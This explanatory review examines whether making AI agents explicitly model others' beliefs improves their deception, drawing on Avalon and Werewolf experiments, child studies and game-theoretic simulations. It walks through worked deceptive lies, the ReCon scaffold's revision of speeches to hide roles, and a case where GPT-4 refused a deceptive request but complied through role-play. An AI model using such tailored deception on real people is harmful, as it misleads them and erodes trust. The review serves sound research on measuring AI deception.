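# Does explicitly modeling other agents make AI systems better at deception and manipulation?

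## What explicit other-modeling is and how its effect on deception is measured

Explicit other-modeling is a step in which an AI agent states its estimate of what another party believes, wants or will probably do, and then uses that estimate to choose what to say or do. Most of these agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers add the step because tracking other people's beliefs helps in conversation, teamwork and bargaining. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the same ability can support cooperation and enable deception. To test how much the step improves an agent's skill at deception, researchers have mostly used games in which some players must lie to win.

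Avalon is a hidden-role game, in which a secret minority wins by passing as members of the majority. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 250 annotated five-player games, each with three good players and two evil ones. Only the evil players know which side everyone is on. Each round, a small team goes on a quest. Every member secretly plays a pass or fail card, and a single fail card makes the quest fail. The players then argue about who played it. In one sample round, a two-person quest fails, a good player accuses one of the evil players, and the accused player deflects.

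Suppose a language model plays Ben, who went on the quest with Carla, a good player. Ana, who stayed behind, accuses him. If Ben doesn't model Ana at all, he replies, "I'm good, and I played a pass card." He would say the same to any accuser, whatever she had seen.

Ben now takes a first-order step before he speaks. He notes privately that Ana saw one fail card and two names, so she cannot yet tell whether he or Carla did it. He says, "One of us two did it, and I know it wasn't me." This lie fits what Ana saw and gives her another suspect.

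A second-order step adds a note on what Ana thinks of Ben. She expects a saboteur to blame his teammate at once, so pointing at Carla will count against him. Instead he says, "I'd suspect me too. Leave both of us off the next team." An innocent player might well offer that. If the next quest takes three players, the offer does Ben no harm, because the three who remain include his evil partner.

An agent using first-order modeling represents what the other party thinks, and one using second-order modeling represents what the other party thinks about the agent itself. (Psychologists use "second-order" more widely, for any belief about a belief.) Both rest on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behavior from them. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, traces the term to a 1978 paper on chimpanzees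 by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Saad and colleagues argue that a deceiver reasons one order above the target. They also cite behavioral models in which people mostly stop at the first or second order, so going higher may gain little against human targets.

A language model may track other agents' beliefs without writing anything down. A scaffold usually makes this modeling explicit, using prompts, modules and program code to make the model reason in set steps without changing what it learned in training. Explicit modeling can fail because the estimate of the other agent's beliefs is wrong or because the model uses it poorly. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separated these two causes in a repeated hide-and-seek game against programmed opponents whose exact beliefs the experimenters could determine. In that game at least, GPT-5.4 had more trouble forming the estimate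 than using it. When they gave it the opponent's true beliefs, its agreement with the best available move rose from 66.7% to 96.3% over 54 decisions. Asking it to write its own belief reports brought no consistent gain in predicting the opponent.

### Deception, manipulation and persuasion

Saad and colleagues define deception as intentionally leading a target to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks false, in order to advance the deceiver's own goal. This includes reinforcing a mistake the target has already made, and the deceiver's words don't have to be false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition from Ward and colleagues that also doesn't require lying and can be applied without access to a system's inner states. Under that definition, an agent deceives when it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target accepts something false,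 and the agent does not itself act as though that falsehood were true.

Manipulation means steering someone's choices in ways that bypass or exploit their reasoning. A companion app can do this without lying, for example by making its user feel guilty about logging off. Persuasion is the broadest of these terms and covers any change of attitude or choice through communication, whether fair or unfair. An experiment that measures only whether people changed their minds therefore cannot distinguish more effective deception from more effective honest argument.

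### When a lie needs a model of the listener

The classic argument that deception requires theory of mind comes from the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) summarize it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, giving another person a false belief is a step toward the deceiver's goal, and nobody can plan that step without understanding that other people can be wrong. One may add that the deceiver needs to know what the target believes now, since telling Ana that the quest succeeded won't work if she has seen the fail card.

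In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 experiment, whose abstract appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, children watched a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moved it, and the children were asked where the character would look when he returned. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds consistently pointed to the original place, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9. Later in the story, the character wanted to mislead a rival about where the object was. Because he was still mistaken himself, his lie would accidentally send the rival to the right place. Children who had understood the character's belief used it to work out what he would tell the rival 85% of the time.

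Some deception doesn't require modeling the target. A scammer can send the same lie to a million addresses and wait for the few who fall for it, and a card player can learn that raising on weak hands is profitable without considering the opponent. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) studied bluffing by poker agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The agents made simple bluffs, which ignore the opponent, in 14% to 25% of hands, whether or not they could keep notes between hands. Only agents with notes made bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold. They did so in 18.2% of hands with poker instructions and 11.6% without.

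Researchers of child development have an older version of the same dispute. *Small-scale deceit* (1989) tested children from age two and a half in a hide-and-seek board game and set its results against the claim that children under about four lack the understanding that deceit requires. A toddler who covers her tracks might understand false belief, or might only have learned that covering tracks works. For AI, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) avoids this question by counting any behavior that induces false beliefs to the system's benefit, regardless of the internal process behind it. Under that definition, an agent without the modeling step may already deceive quite well, so the step has to improve on fixed lies and learned bluffs to show an effect.

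### Three routes to better deception

The simplest way other-modeling could help an agent deceive is by keeping it from giving itself away. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) report that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled to play *LieCraft*, a hidden-role game for testing language models, and that some said outright that they were defectors, the game's saboteurs. An agent that considers what its listeners would conclude from a draft reply can remove phrases that reveal its role. An agent given a one-line instruction to keep its role secret might do the same, so this kind of improvement is weak evidence for theory of mind.

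Other-modeling could also help an agent choose lies that fit what the target already knows, as Ben's first-order reply did. A general instruction to be discreet can't replace other-modeling here, because a lie that works on Ana would fail on Carla, who knows which card she played.

Finally, the agent could choose whom to push and when, for example by approaching a wavering voter rather than a convinced one, or by raising an alarm just before the vote. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 factors that contribute to deceiving people into three groups that roughly match these routes. Five factors mainly conceal the truth, six mainly create false belief, and ten, such as urgency and scarcity, trigger hasty, reflexive action. These counts don't measure how strong the factors are, but they suggest that a deceiver may gain as much from knowing when a target is rushed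 as from knowing what she believes.

A win rate combines all of these routes, but experimenters can check for each one separately by counting revealed secrets, asking targets what they believe before and after a message, or recording whose vote changed and when.

### Measuring amplification

Amplification is the increase in success at deceiving or steering others caused by adding other-modeling, with everything else held fixed. The basic tool for measuring it is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. The same model plays the same deceptive role with and without the other-modeling step, and the difference in success is the estimate of amplification.

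That covers one side of the table. A scaffold such as Recursive Contemplation, which its developers built for Avalon, can serve honest players too: the detector can ask what the liar wants her to believe. If both sides gain equally, win rates stand still even though the lies have improved. The remedy is a four-cell design, in which neither side has the scaffold, only the deceivers have it, only the detectors have it, or both do. Write *W*(*d*, *t*) for the deceivers' win rate, with *d* = 1 if the deceivers have the scaffold and *t* = 1 if the detectors do. Then:

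- *W*(1,0) − *W*(0,0) is the deceivers' gain against unaided detectors.
- *W*(0,0) − *W*(0,1) is the detectors' gain against unaided deceivers.
- *W*(1,1) − *W*(0,0) is the shift when everybody adopts the scaffold.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests all four cells in nine-player Werewolf, where three hidden werewolves kill at night and the players debate and vote someone out by day. The scaffold is a program that keeps a running probability for each player's role and inserts a summary into the agent's prompt.

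| Who receives the role estimates | Games | Good side wins | Werewolves win | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 200 | 20.5% | 79.5% | ±5.6 |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 74.7% | ±7.0 |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 68.7% | ±7.4 |
| Both sides | 200 | 39.0% | 61.0% | ±6.8 |

Unexpectedly, the third row shows that werewolves who received the estimates did 10.8 points worse. By a standard two-sample calculation, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way, so the loss is probably real but could be tiny. The good side's gain of 4.8 points has a similar margin, so there may be no real gain. Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism unresolved, and note that when both sides had the estimates, agents' actions matched the program's top recommendation only about 21% of the time. The third row also doesn't prove that other-modeling harms deceivers,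 because the program only estimates who holds which role. A werewolf already knows its fellow wolves but lacks an estimate of whom the villagers suspect.

### Capability and propensity

Most hidden-role games measure how well a system deceives when it tries (capability) but not how often it tries (propensity), because the rules order some players to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues more generally that when a prompt gives a model a deceptive aim, the model's success is not evidence that the aim arose within the model.

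To observe a model's propensity to deceive, an experimenter has to leave the choice open. Olson and colleagues let players pick their side in secret and found that propensity did not match skill. Of twelve models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to be a saboteur least often but was the best at it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) instead compares the same model's behavior with no instruction and with an order to deceive.

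How often an AI system lies does not show how skilled it is at lying. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving win rates. An other-modeling step could likewise increase the number of lies without making them better, and a study that reports only that number would record the increase as amplification.

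### Confounds and small samples

Three confounds recur. The added step may call a stronger language model than the one that plays the rest of the game, so the agent may do better because it is more capable overall. The step also adds computation, and a second look at a draft might help whatever the agent thinks about during it. And the prompt for the step may advise deceit as well as ask for a model of the target, as in "What does Ana believe, and how can you use it?" A fair test therefore uses one language model throughout, gives the comparison agent an equally long step on some other subject, and keeps tactical advice the same in both versions. It can also give the agent shuffled beliefs in place of the target's true ones. If the shuffled beliefs work as well, the improvement did not come from the content of the agent's model of the target.

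Few experiments meet all these conditions. In Lin and Hou's poker study, the agents with memory were invited to write notes and the others were forbidden to, so prompted reflection could explain part of the contrast. Xie and colleagues asked models to estimate the opponent's strategy and predict its next move before acting. GPT-5.4 scored 9.0 points more per 50-round match as the hider (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1) but showed no clear gain as the seeker. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, played the hider against a simple opponent that repeats winning moves and drops losing ones, and its score fell by 31.9 points. But the Qwen runs also differed in prompt, software and computing budget, and the hider's instructions were ambiguous, so the prediction step may not explain the whole drop.

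Sample size is the other weakness, since many game studies play only 20 or 30 games per condition. Twelve wins in 20 games is a 60% win rate, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for win-or-lose outcomes, runs from 39% to 78%. Comparisons between two conditions are even less certain. If a deceiver wins 15 of 30 games without the scaffold and 21 of 30 with it, the apparent gain is 20 points, but the usual 95% interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 44. Even that interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that the usual error bars understate uncertainty. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For single win rates, they recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

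An experiment needs about 385 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 60%. Replaying the same deals with and without the scaffold can make the comparison more precise. Gao and colleagues did this for their two 200-game conditions. When both sides had role estimates, 58 deals changed to a good-side win and 21 changed the other way. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

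## Children taught perspective-taking, and simulated buyers and sellers

Experiments on language models rarely isolate the effect of modeling other agents. Studies of children and simulated traders come closer. Psychologists have taught young children to reason about other people's beliefs and then counted how often they lied. Computer scientists have built traders that have the same goals and differ only in how deeply they model each other.

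### Teaching three-year-olds about false beliefs

Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, used a hiding game that a child could win only by lying. The child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter closed her eyes. She then asked where it was, picked whichever cup the child pointed to, and kept the candy if she found it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers continued only with the 42 children, aged about three, who told the truth in all ten rounds.

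The researchers randomly assigned these children to one of two courses of six sessions, held every other day. One course taught theory of mind. In a typical exercise, a child guessed that a pencil box held pencils, then found something else inside. The child then had to work out what a person who hadn't opened the box would expect to find. The other course covered quantitative reasoning, so both groups got similar amounts of practice and adult attention.

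Afterward the children played the hiding game again. Those who had studied theory of mind lied in about 6 of 10 rounds, while the control group lied in fewer than 2, according to the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in Jefferson Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference lasted at least a month. Simple trial and error can't explain it, because both groups had lost candy by telling the truth and had the same chance to learn from that.

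This experiment is good evidence that learning about other minds can cause lying, but weaker evidence that it improves skill at lying. The experimenter believed everything the children told her, so a clumsy lie won as much candy as a clever one. The training may have made the children able to lie, more willing to lie, or both. Language models can already produce false statements on request, so a closer parallel would be to train children who already lie, but badly, and test whether their lies become more convincing.

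Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a modest correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying. Squaring the correlation shows that about 5% of the variation in lying is associated with variation in theory of mind. A causal effect can still produce a small correlation, because a child who understands false beliefs may have no reason to lie or may blurt out the truth.

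Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, report more mixed evidence. They tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting just before age four. The children's understanding of false beliefs did not predict how much their lying would develop. Their self-control was a better predictor, as were their understanding that people want different things and their understanding that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it. Lying also predicted later progress in understanding how beliefs shape emotions, so the influence seemed to run in the other direction too.

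These results may be compatible. To win the hiding game, a child has to understand that the experimenter wants the candy and didn't see where it went. The course by Ding and colleagues included several kinds of theory-of-mind task, and the children may have benefited more from the simpler lessons about wanting and seeing than from the one about false beliefs. The Association for Psychological Science notes that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the training's components.

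Theory-of-mind training can also encourage polite lies. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* reports on 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had all admitted to disliking a disappointing gift. After four sessions of conversation about other people's thoughts and feelings, the trained children were more likely than the control group to tell a polite lie. The effect had faded six months later. How children use a better model of other people evidently depends on what they want, which experimenters have little control over.

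### The buyer who feigns interest

In a simulation, the researcher specifies the agents' motives. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a buyer and a seller who meet once. All buyers have the same kind of payoff, as do all sellers, and neither role is rewarded for deception itself.

The buyer starts between an apple and an orange, walks to one of them and eats it. The seller sees how far away each fruit was and which one the buyer took, but not how much the buyer likes either. It then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer purchases one of them. If *r* is the value of a fruit to the buyer, *d* the cost of walking to it and *m* its price, the buyer's total payoff is

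*r*(fruit eaten) − *d*(fruit eaten) + *r*(fruit bought) − *m*(fruit bought).

The seller's payoff is the price of the fruit it sells. For simplicity, the two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

A naive buyer treats each choice separately and never considers what the seller will learn from the first one. The simplest seller assumes it faces such a buyer and reasons backward from the choice to the taste behind it, using Bayes' rule:

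*p*(*r* | choice) ∝ *P*(choice | *r*, *d*) × *p*(*r*).

The seller starts with a prior, *p*(*r*), and gives more weight to the tastes that would have made the observed choice likely. It then picks the prices with the highest expected income under the updated belief, the posterior.

A simplified version shows how this works. It leaves out the random noise that Alon and colleagues add to the buyer's choices and lets the seller count income from whichever fruit sells. The apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9. At first, the seller considers the buyer equally likely to value the apple at anything from 0 to 10. A naive buyer will walk to the orange only if it values the apple at less than 1.

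If the seller sees the buyer take the orange, it therefore concludes that the orange is worth between 9 and 10 to this buyer. It charges 9 for the orange, or a hair less, and 1 for the apple. If the buyer takes the apple, the seller can rule out only values below 1. Its posterior is now flat from 1 to 10. At an apple price of *m*, buyers who value the apple above *m* will buy it and the rest will buy the orange for 10 − *m*, so the expected income is

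[*m*(10 − *m*) + (10 − *m*)(*m* − 1)] / 9.

This peaks when the apple costs 5.25 and the orange 4.75.

A buyer that values the orange at 10 and the apple at 0 gains 2 if it behaves naively, 1 (10 − 9) from each of two oranges. If it eats the unwanted apple first, it loses 1 but then buys the orange for 4.75 and gains 5.25, for a total of 4.25, more than double the naive gain. Planning this trick requires second-order modeling, because the buyer has to predict what the seller will conclude about it.

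With the fruit at these distances, every buyer who reasons this way takes the apple, whatever its taste. A more sophisticated seller can work out that *P*(apple | *r*) is now 1 for every value of *r*. The choice is therefore uninformative, so the seller's posterior equals its prior and it charges 5 for each fruit.

| Seller's model of the buyer | First choice | Posterior: value of apple | Apple price | Orange price |
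|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Orange | 0 to 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Naive | Apple | 1 to 10 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Feigns interest | Apple | 0 to 10 | 5 | 5 |

Skepticism barely helps the seller here. Averaged over all possible buyers, the seller earns 5.41 when buyers are naive, 4.99 when they fool it, and 5.00 when it sees through them. The skeptical seller no longer draws false conclusions, but it also no longer has the information it used to profit from.

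Alon and colleagues measure that loss with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the choice reduces uncertainty about the buyer's taste. In the small version, mutual information is 0.47 bits for naive buyers and zero once every buyer takes the apple. They measure skepticism by how far the seller's posterior moves from its prior. That distance is zero for a seller that ignores the choice.

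The full model behaves in much the same way. When the apple is very close, the skeptical seller disregards the buyer's choice of an apple. When the apple is farther away than the orange, the seller treats the same choice as strong evidence of preference, since only a buyer who wants an apple would walk that far and give up the chance to bluff. A buyer that anticipates this seller can still mislead it in a few small ways, mostly when the fruits are about equally distant. In most settings, this buyer does what the second-order buyer did.

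This is an unusually clean case of amplification, because the buyers differ only in their model of the seller. But that model is exactly right, because the buyer knows the seller's prior and pricing rule. If the seller actually charged 5 for each fruit whatever it saw, the orange lover would earn 6 by taking the orange first and only 4 by feigning interest in the apple. A buyer with the wrong model would therefore lose 2 by using the trick, when it expected to gain 2.25. Language models face this problem constantly, since they have to guess how a listener will interpret them.

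Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind led to deception only when the two agents' payoffs conflicted.

### Colored Trails, where honesty does as well as lying

Many negotiations include trades that help both sides, so telling the other party what one wants can be useful. Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and colleagues introduced a game, Colored Trails, in which players have both shared and competing interests. Two players use colored chips to travel toward goals on a board. Neither knows the other's goal, and they take turns proposing ways to redistribute the chips. A good deal gives each player the colors it needs, but both also want to keep spare chips.

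Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij tested agents with theory of mind in negotiations of this kind in 2017. The agents gained an advantage by inferring the partner's goal and planning their offers around it, according to Alon's summary in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026). In these models, a zero-order agent learns which offers its partner tends to accept without considering why. A first-order agent considers the partner's goal, and a second-order agent also considers what the partner thinks the agent's goal is, so it can treat each offer as a message. For example, asking for blue chips hints at a goal that lies beyond blue squares.

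Those agents could mislead each other only through their offers. In *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting*, a master's thesis supervised by de Weerd and Verbrugge, Brok (2023) let them lie outright. Each agent could send a message naming a location as its goal, truthfully or not. Unlike language-model negotiators, the agents could send no other kind of message, so every lie was easy to identify.

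Honest agents did as well overall as agents that could lie. Moving to a higher order of theory of mind helped more than gaining the ability to lie, and the order of theory of mind mattered more than having the message channel at all.

The buyer-seller model suggests a reason. In that model, the buyer gained by hiding its taste because the seller used whatever it learned to raise the price. In Colored Trails, a partner that believes a false goal will offer chips for the wrong journey, so the liar may get a generous offer that it can't use. This is an inference from the rules, and lies might help in more specific situations that Brok leaves to future work. Still, an agent that earns more after gaining theory of mind may have become better at finding good trades rather than at deceiving.

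### Suspicion and its costs

The skeptical seller was right to distrust the buyer. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when such an agent meets someone harmless. They used a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender offers a receiver a share of some money in each round. The two split the money as proposed if the receiver accepts, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

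One of the two simplest kinds of sender makes random offers and ignores the receiver's replies. The other bargains, offering less after an acceptance and more after a refusal. A receiver that can tell them apart should accept any offer from the random sender, because refusing won't change the next one, and should refuse low offers from the bargainer until the offers stop rising.

A sender that models this receiver can exploit it by pretending to be random. The sender opens with a high offer, which a bargainer would almost never make. The receiver concludes it faces a random sender, and from then on the sender can offer very little. The low offers that follow don't reveal the deception, because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular sequence. In 12-round simulations in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), the deceiver kept 40% to 70%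 more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum acceptable share.

A receiver that reasons one step deeper knows about this disguise and can resist it, but it also expects trickery from senders that intend none. Alon and colleagues call this overmentalizing and give the example of a friend who doesn't return a wave. Most likely the friend didn't see it. A deeper reading is that the friend saw it and chose to ignore it, and a still deeper one is that the friend staged the encounter to cause hurt. In the simulations, receivers that read such plans into sincere offers overreacted and lost money.

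This error is partly built into the model, because its agents always assume that a counterpart reasons exactly one step less deeply than they do. A deep reasoner therefore never considers that it might be facing an ordinary, simple bargainer. An agent that weighed several possible depths might resist bluffs without becoming paranoid, which Alon (2026) regards as possible but computationally demanding. For now, the finding shows that a fixed and mistaken assumption about the other party does harm, which is a narrower claim than that deep modeling makes agents suspicious.

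### An alarm for agents that reason less deeply

A shallow agent can also defend itself without modeling the other party more deeply. The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) lets it notice that its model of the other party is failing, even if it cannot understand the deception. IPOMDP stands for "interactive partially observable Markov decision process", the mathematical framework that these models share for agents that hold beliefs about one another's beliefs.

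After each round, the receiver runs two checks against every type of sender it knows about:

- Do the offers look like that sender's behavior? A run of nearly identical low offers is too regular for a random sender. The program detects this by compressing the sequence with gzip, a common file-compression tool, because repetitive data shrink more than varied data do.
- Has the receiver earned about as much in total as it should have with such a sender?

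If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types remain, the receiver concludes that its opponent is outside its model and stops acting on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every further offer, a policy known as grim trigger. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it switches to minimax, which limits the damage a worst-case opponent can do.

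Refusing money hurts the receiver too, so the policy works mainly as a threat. Alon and colleagues assumed that the deceiver knew exactly how the alarm worked. The deceiver still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible total, which narrowed the income gap. Under stricter settings, the game was no longer worth playing for the sender with the higher minimum share.

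Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, with 50 simulations of each, and found that sensitive alarms also went off against senders that really were random. The receiver then punished an innocent partner and earned less, the same outcome as overmentalizing. Designers can adjust the alarm's sensitivity, but they have no examples of the deceiver to guide them, because it lies outside the agent's model by definition.

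### Does deception drive an arms race?

Saad and colleagues claim that a deceiver reasons one order above its target. This suggests a contest with no obvious end, since each side would gain by reasoning one step deeper than the other. Stefan Sarkadi, a co-author of the ℵ-IPOMDP paper, argued for this in 2023, saying that deception makes higher-level theory of mind emerge in societies of artificial agents. Alon (2026) counters with his own results, in which agents with too much theory of mind harmed themselves.

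Sarkadi's and Alon's positions can be partly reconciled, because Sarkadi's claim is about how deception affects a whole society over time, whereas Alon's simulations pair individual agents with fixed reasoning depths. If most partners are sincere, the self-harm Alon found would slow an arms race, since a suspicious agent would keep losing out by acting on false alarms. The same suspicion would be justified more often if deceivers were common.

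In the buyer-seller model, deeper modeling stops helping much for a different reason. Once the seller ignores the buyer's choice, a buyer who reasons more deeply has almost nothing left to manipulate. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) similarly limits its deceivers to second-order modeling, citing earlier research in which first- and second-order agents beat shallower opponents but deeper recursion added little.

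Computation also limits how deeply an agent can reason about its counterpart. An agent that considers *M* possible models of its counterpart must solve *M*ᵏ planning problems to reason *k* levels deep. With five models, it must solve 25 problems at two levels and 625 at four. In the buyer-seller paper, Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason 1.6 levels deep on average.

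## Avalon: the same scaffold given to honest and deceptive players

Unlike the simulated buyers, a language model in conversation has to guess what the other side will believe. Recursive Contemplation (ReCon) is a scaffold that makes a model write down these guesses before it speaks. *Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to protect language models from deceivers. *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added more baselines and a second benchmark. The models tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, but the experiment gave the same scaffold to honest and deceptive players in turn, which filled three of the four cells needed to measure amplification.

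### The six-player game

Four players are good and two are evil. The evil players, Morgana and the Assassin, know each other. Among the good players, Merlin knows who both evil players are. Percival knows that two particular players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which, and the two Loyal Servants know only their own role. Each round, a leader proposes a team for a quest, the players discuss it, and the team goes on the quest if a majority approves. Otherwise the next player becomes leader. Only evil players may sabotage a quest, and one sabotage makes it fail, as in the five-player game. Evil wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, the Assassin gets one guess at who Merlin is, and evil still wins if the guess is correct. Merlin therefore has to guide the other good players without seeming to know too much.

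### How Recursive Contemplation works

Before each speech, the agent goes through five steps. Let *H* be the discussion so far, *I* the private information from the agent's role, and *G* its latest guess at everyone's roles. The sign ~ means that the language model generates the item on the left from the items in parentheses. Each step also has its own written instructions, not shown here.

1. **Role guess:** *G*′ ~ FirstOrder(*H*, *I*, *G*). The agent guesses each player's role from past quests and speeches, and marks each guess as certain or unknown. *G*′ then replaces *G*.
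2. **Private thought:** *T* ~ Think(*H*, *I*, *G*′). It plans how to reach its goal.
3. **Draft speech:** *S* ~ Speak(*T*, *G*′, *H*, *I*).
4. **Predicted reaction:** *O* ~ SecondOrder(*S*, *I*, *H*). It considers how each of the other roles, good and evil, would take the draft, and whether the draft gives its own role away.
5. **Revision:** *T*′, *S*′ ~ Refine(*T*, *S*, *H*, *O*, *I*). It rewrites both the thought and the speech.

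The other players hear only the revised speech, which is added to the record (*H* ← *H* ∪ {*S*′}). Wang and colleagues call the first three steps "formulation" and the last two "refinement".

In one of the paper's examples, Merlin drafts a speech announcing that it is Merlin and that Player 3 is Morgana, which would make the Assassin's guess easy. In the revised speech, Merlin instead talks about trying out new team members. In another example, an Assassin reasons privately that it should neither fully support nor fully oppose a proposed team, to avoid standing out. It then says that the proposed players look like good choices but nobody should rush to conclusions.

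The main comparison agent used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step but not to consider what others believe. Both kinds of agent received the same game instructions, which told evil players to get exactly one of their own onto each team if possible, and to sabotage by default even if that risked exposure. The second instruction discourages patient deception, such as letting early quests succeed to earn trust.

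Getting the models to lie was not difficult. GPT-4 refused a plain request for a deceptive message but wrote one when asked to play Morgana.

### Three cells out of four

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon on the good side against evil players using chain-of-thought, and on the evil side against good players who also used ReCon. They ran about 20 games per condition. The game counts below are reconstructed from the percentages, and the ranges are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from those counts.

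| Who uses ReCon | Good wins | Evil wins | Likely count for evil | Range for evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 15.0% | 85.0% | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| Good side only | 83.3% | 16.7% | 3 of 18 | 6% to 39% |
| Both sides | 19.4% (as printed) | 70.6% | 12 of 17 | 47% to 87% |
| Evil side only | not tested | not tested | – | – |

In games where both sides used ReCon, the printed win rates are 70.6% for evil and 19.4% for good, which add up to only 90%. Avalon has no draws, and unfinished games don't seem to explain the gap. With fewer than 50 games, 70.6% can only be 12 wins in 17 or 24 in 34, and neither total can produce 19.4%. Either way, good would have won the remaining 29.4%, so 19.4% is probably a one-digit misprint. Correcting it would strengthen the paper's case, because good's improvement over the 15% baseline would be 14 points instead of 4.

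Evil's 16.7% win rate against ReCon-using opponents is inferred from good's 83.3%, because the paper shows evil's results in a bar chart without printing this value. For the evil side, Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a gap this large in win rates would arise by chance about 16 times in 10,000 if ReCon made no difference. An ordinary test of 3 wins in 18 games against 12 in 17 gives about 0.0013, which supports the inferred figure because it is close to the reported p-value, given that they used a slightly different method.

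### Does ReCon favor the honest side?

In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could use ReCon to refine deception. They reply that evil's win rate falls from 85.0% to 70.6% when both sides switch from chain-of-thought to ReCon, and conclude that the method helps people detect deception more than it helps people practice it.

With *W* again standing for the deceivers' win rate (the deceivers' scaffold comes first in the parentheses, the detectors' second), the three tested cells give:

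- *W*(0,0) − *W*(0,1) = 85.0 − 16.7 = 68.3 points, the detectors' gain against unaided deceivers.
- *W*(1,1) − *W*(0,1) = 70.6 − 16.7 = 53.9 points, the deceivers' gain against detectors who already have the scaffold.
- *W*(1,1) − *W*(0,0) = 70.6 − 85.0 = −14.4 points, the shift when everybody adopts it.

The claim that ReCon favors honest players rests on the 14.4-point shift, which is the difference between the good side's gain from ReCon and the deceivers' gain. A deceiver deciding whether to use ReCon would care more about their own side's 53.9-point gain, which wins back almost four-fifths of what the good side had gained.

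The 95% interval for the deceivers' gain runs from 26 to 82 points, so some gain is very likely. The interval for the shift when everybody adopts ReCon runs from a 41-point loss for the evil side to a 12-point gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ReCon made these deceivers more successful against prepared opponents, but weak evidence that honest players would be better off if everybody adopted it.

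The untested condition, in which only the deceivers have ReCon, most closely resembles a scaffolded agent talking to ordinary people. Win rates in this version of Avalon would be a poor measure of ReCon's effect in that condition, because evil already won 85% of games without help and could gain at most 15 percentage points. To see an improvement, an experimenter would have to make the game harder for evil or measure something else, such as how confidently the good players trusted the liars.

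Wang and colleagues also argue that ReCon makes deception easier to supervise. In one example, a chain-of-thought Morgana leaves her ally off a proposed team to win trust, but her visible reasoning omits this motive. With ReCon, the private thoughts include the plan. This would help an operator catch an agent lying, provided the written thoughts reflect what drives the speech. Wang and colleagues admit that this link is hard to establish, though they found the thoughts consistently in line with each agent's interests. Recording the thoughts doesn't protect the other players, who never see them, and is no safeguard against an operator who wants the lies to succeed.

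### A model of the listener, or just a second draft?

ReCon adds several things at once, including a better language model. In the ChatGPT version, GPT-3.5 wrote the first thought and draft, and GPT-4 refined them. The chain-of-thought agents used GPT-3.5 throughout. When Wang and colleagues gave the good side GPT-4 with plain chain-of-thought, its win rate rose from 15% to 40%. So 25 of the 68 points that ReCon added for good players could have come from the stronger model alone.

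They report no such control for evil. When only the good side had ReCon, it also had GPT-4's help while evil did not. Giving ReCon to evil as well meant both sides had GPT-4's help, and evil went back to winning most games. Some of the deceivers' 53.9 points may therefore come from access to GPT-4, and the experiment can't show how many.

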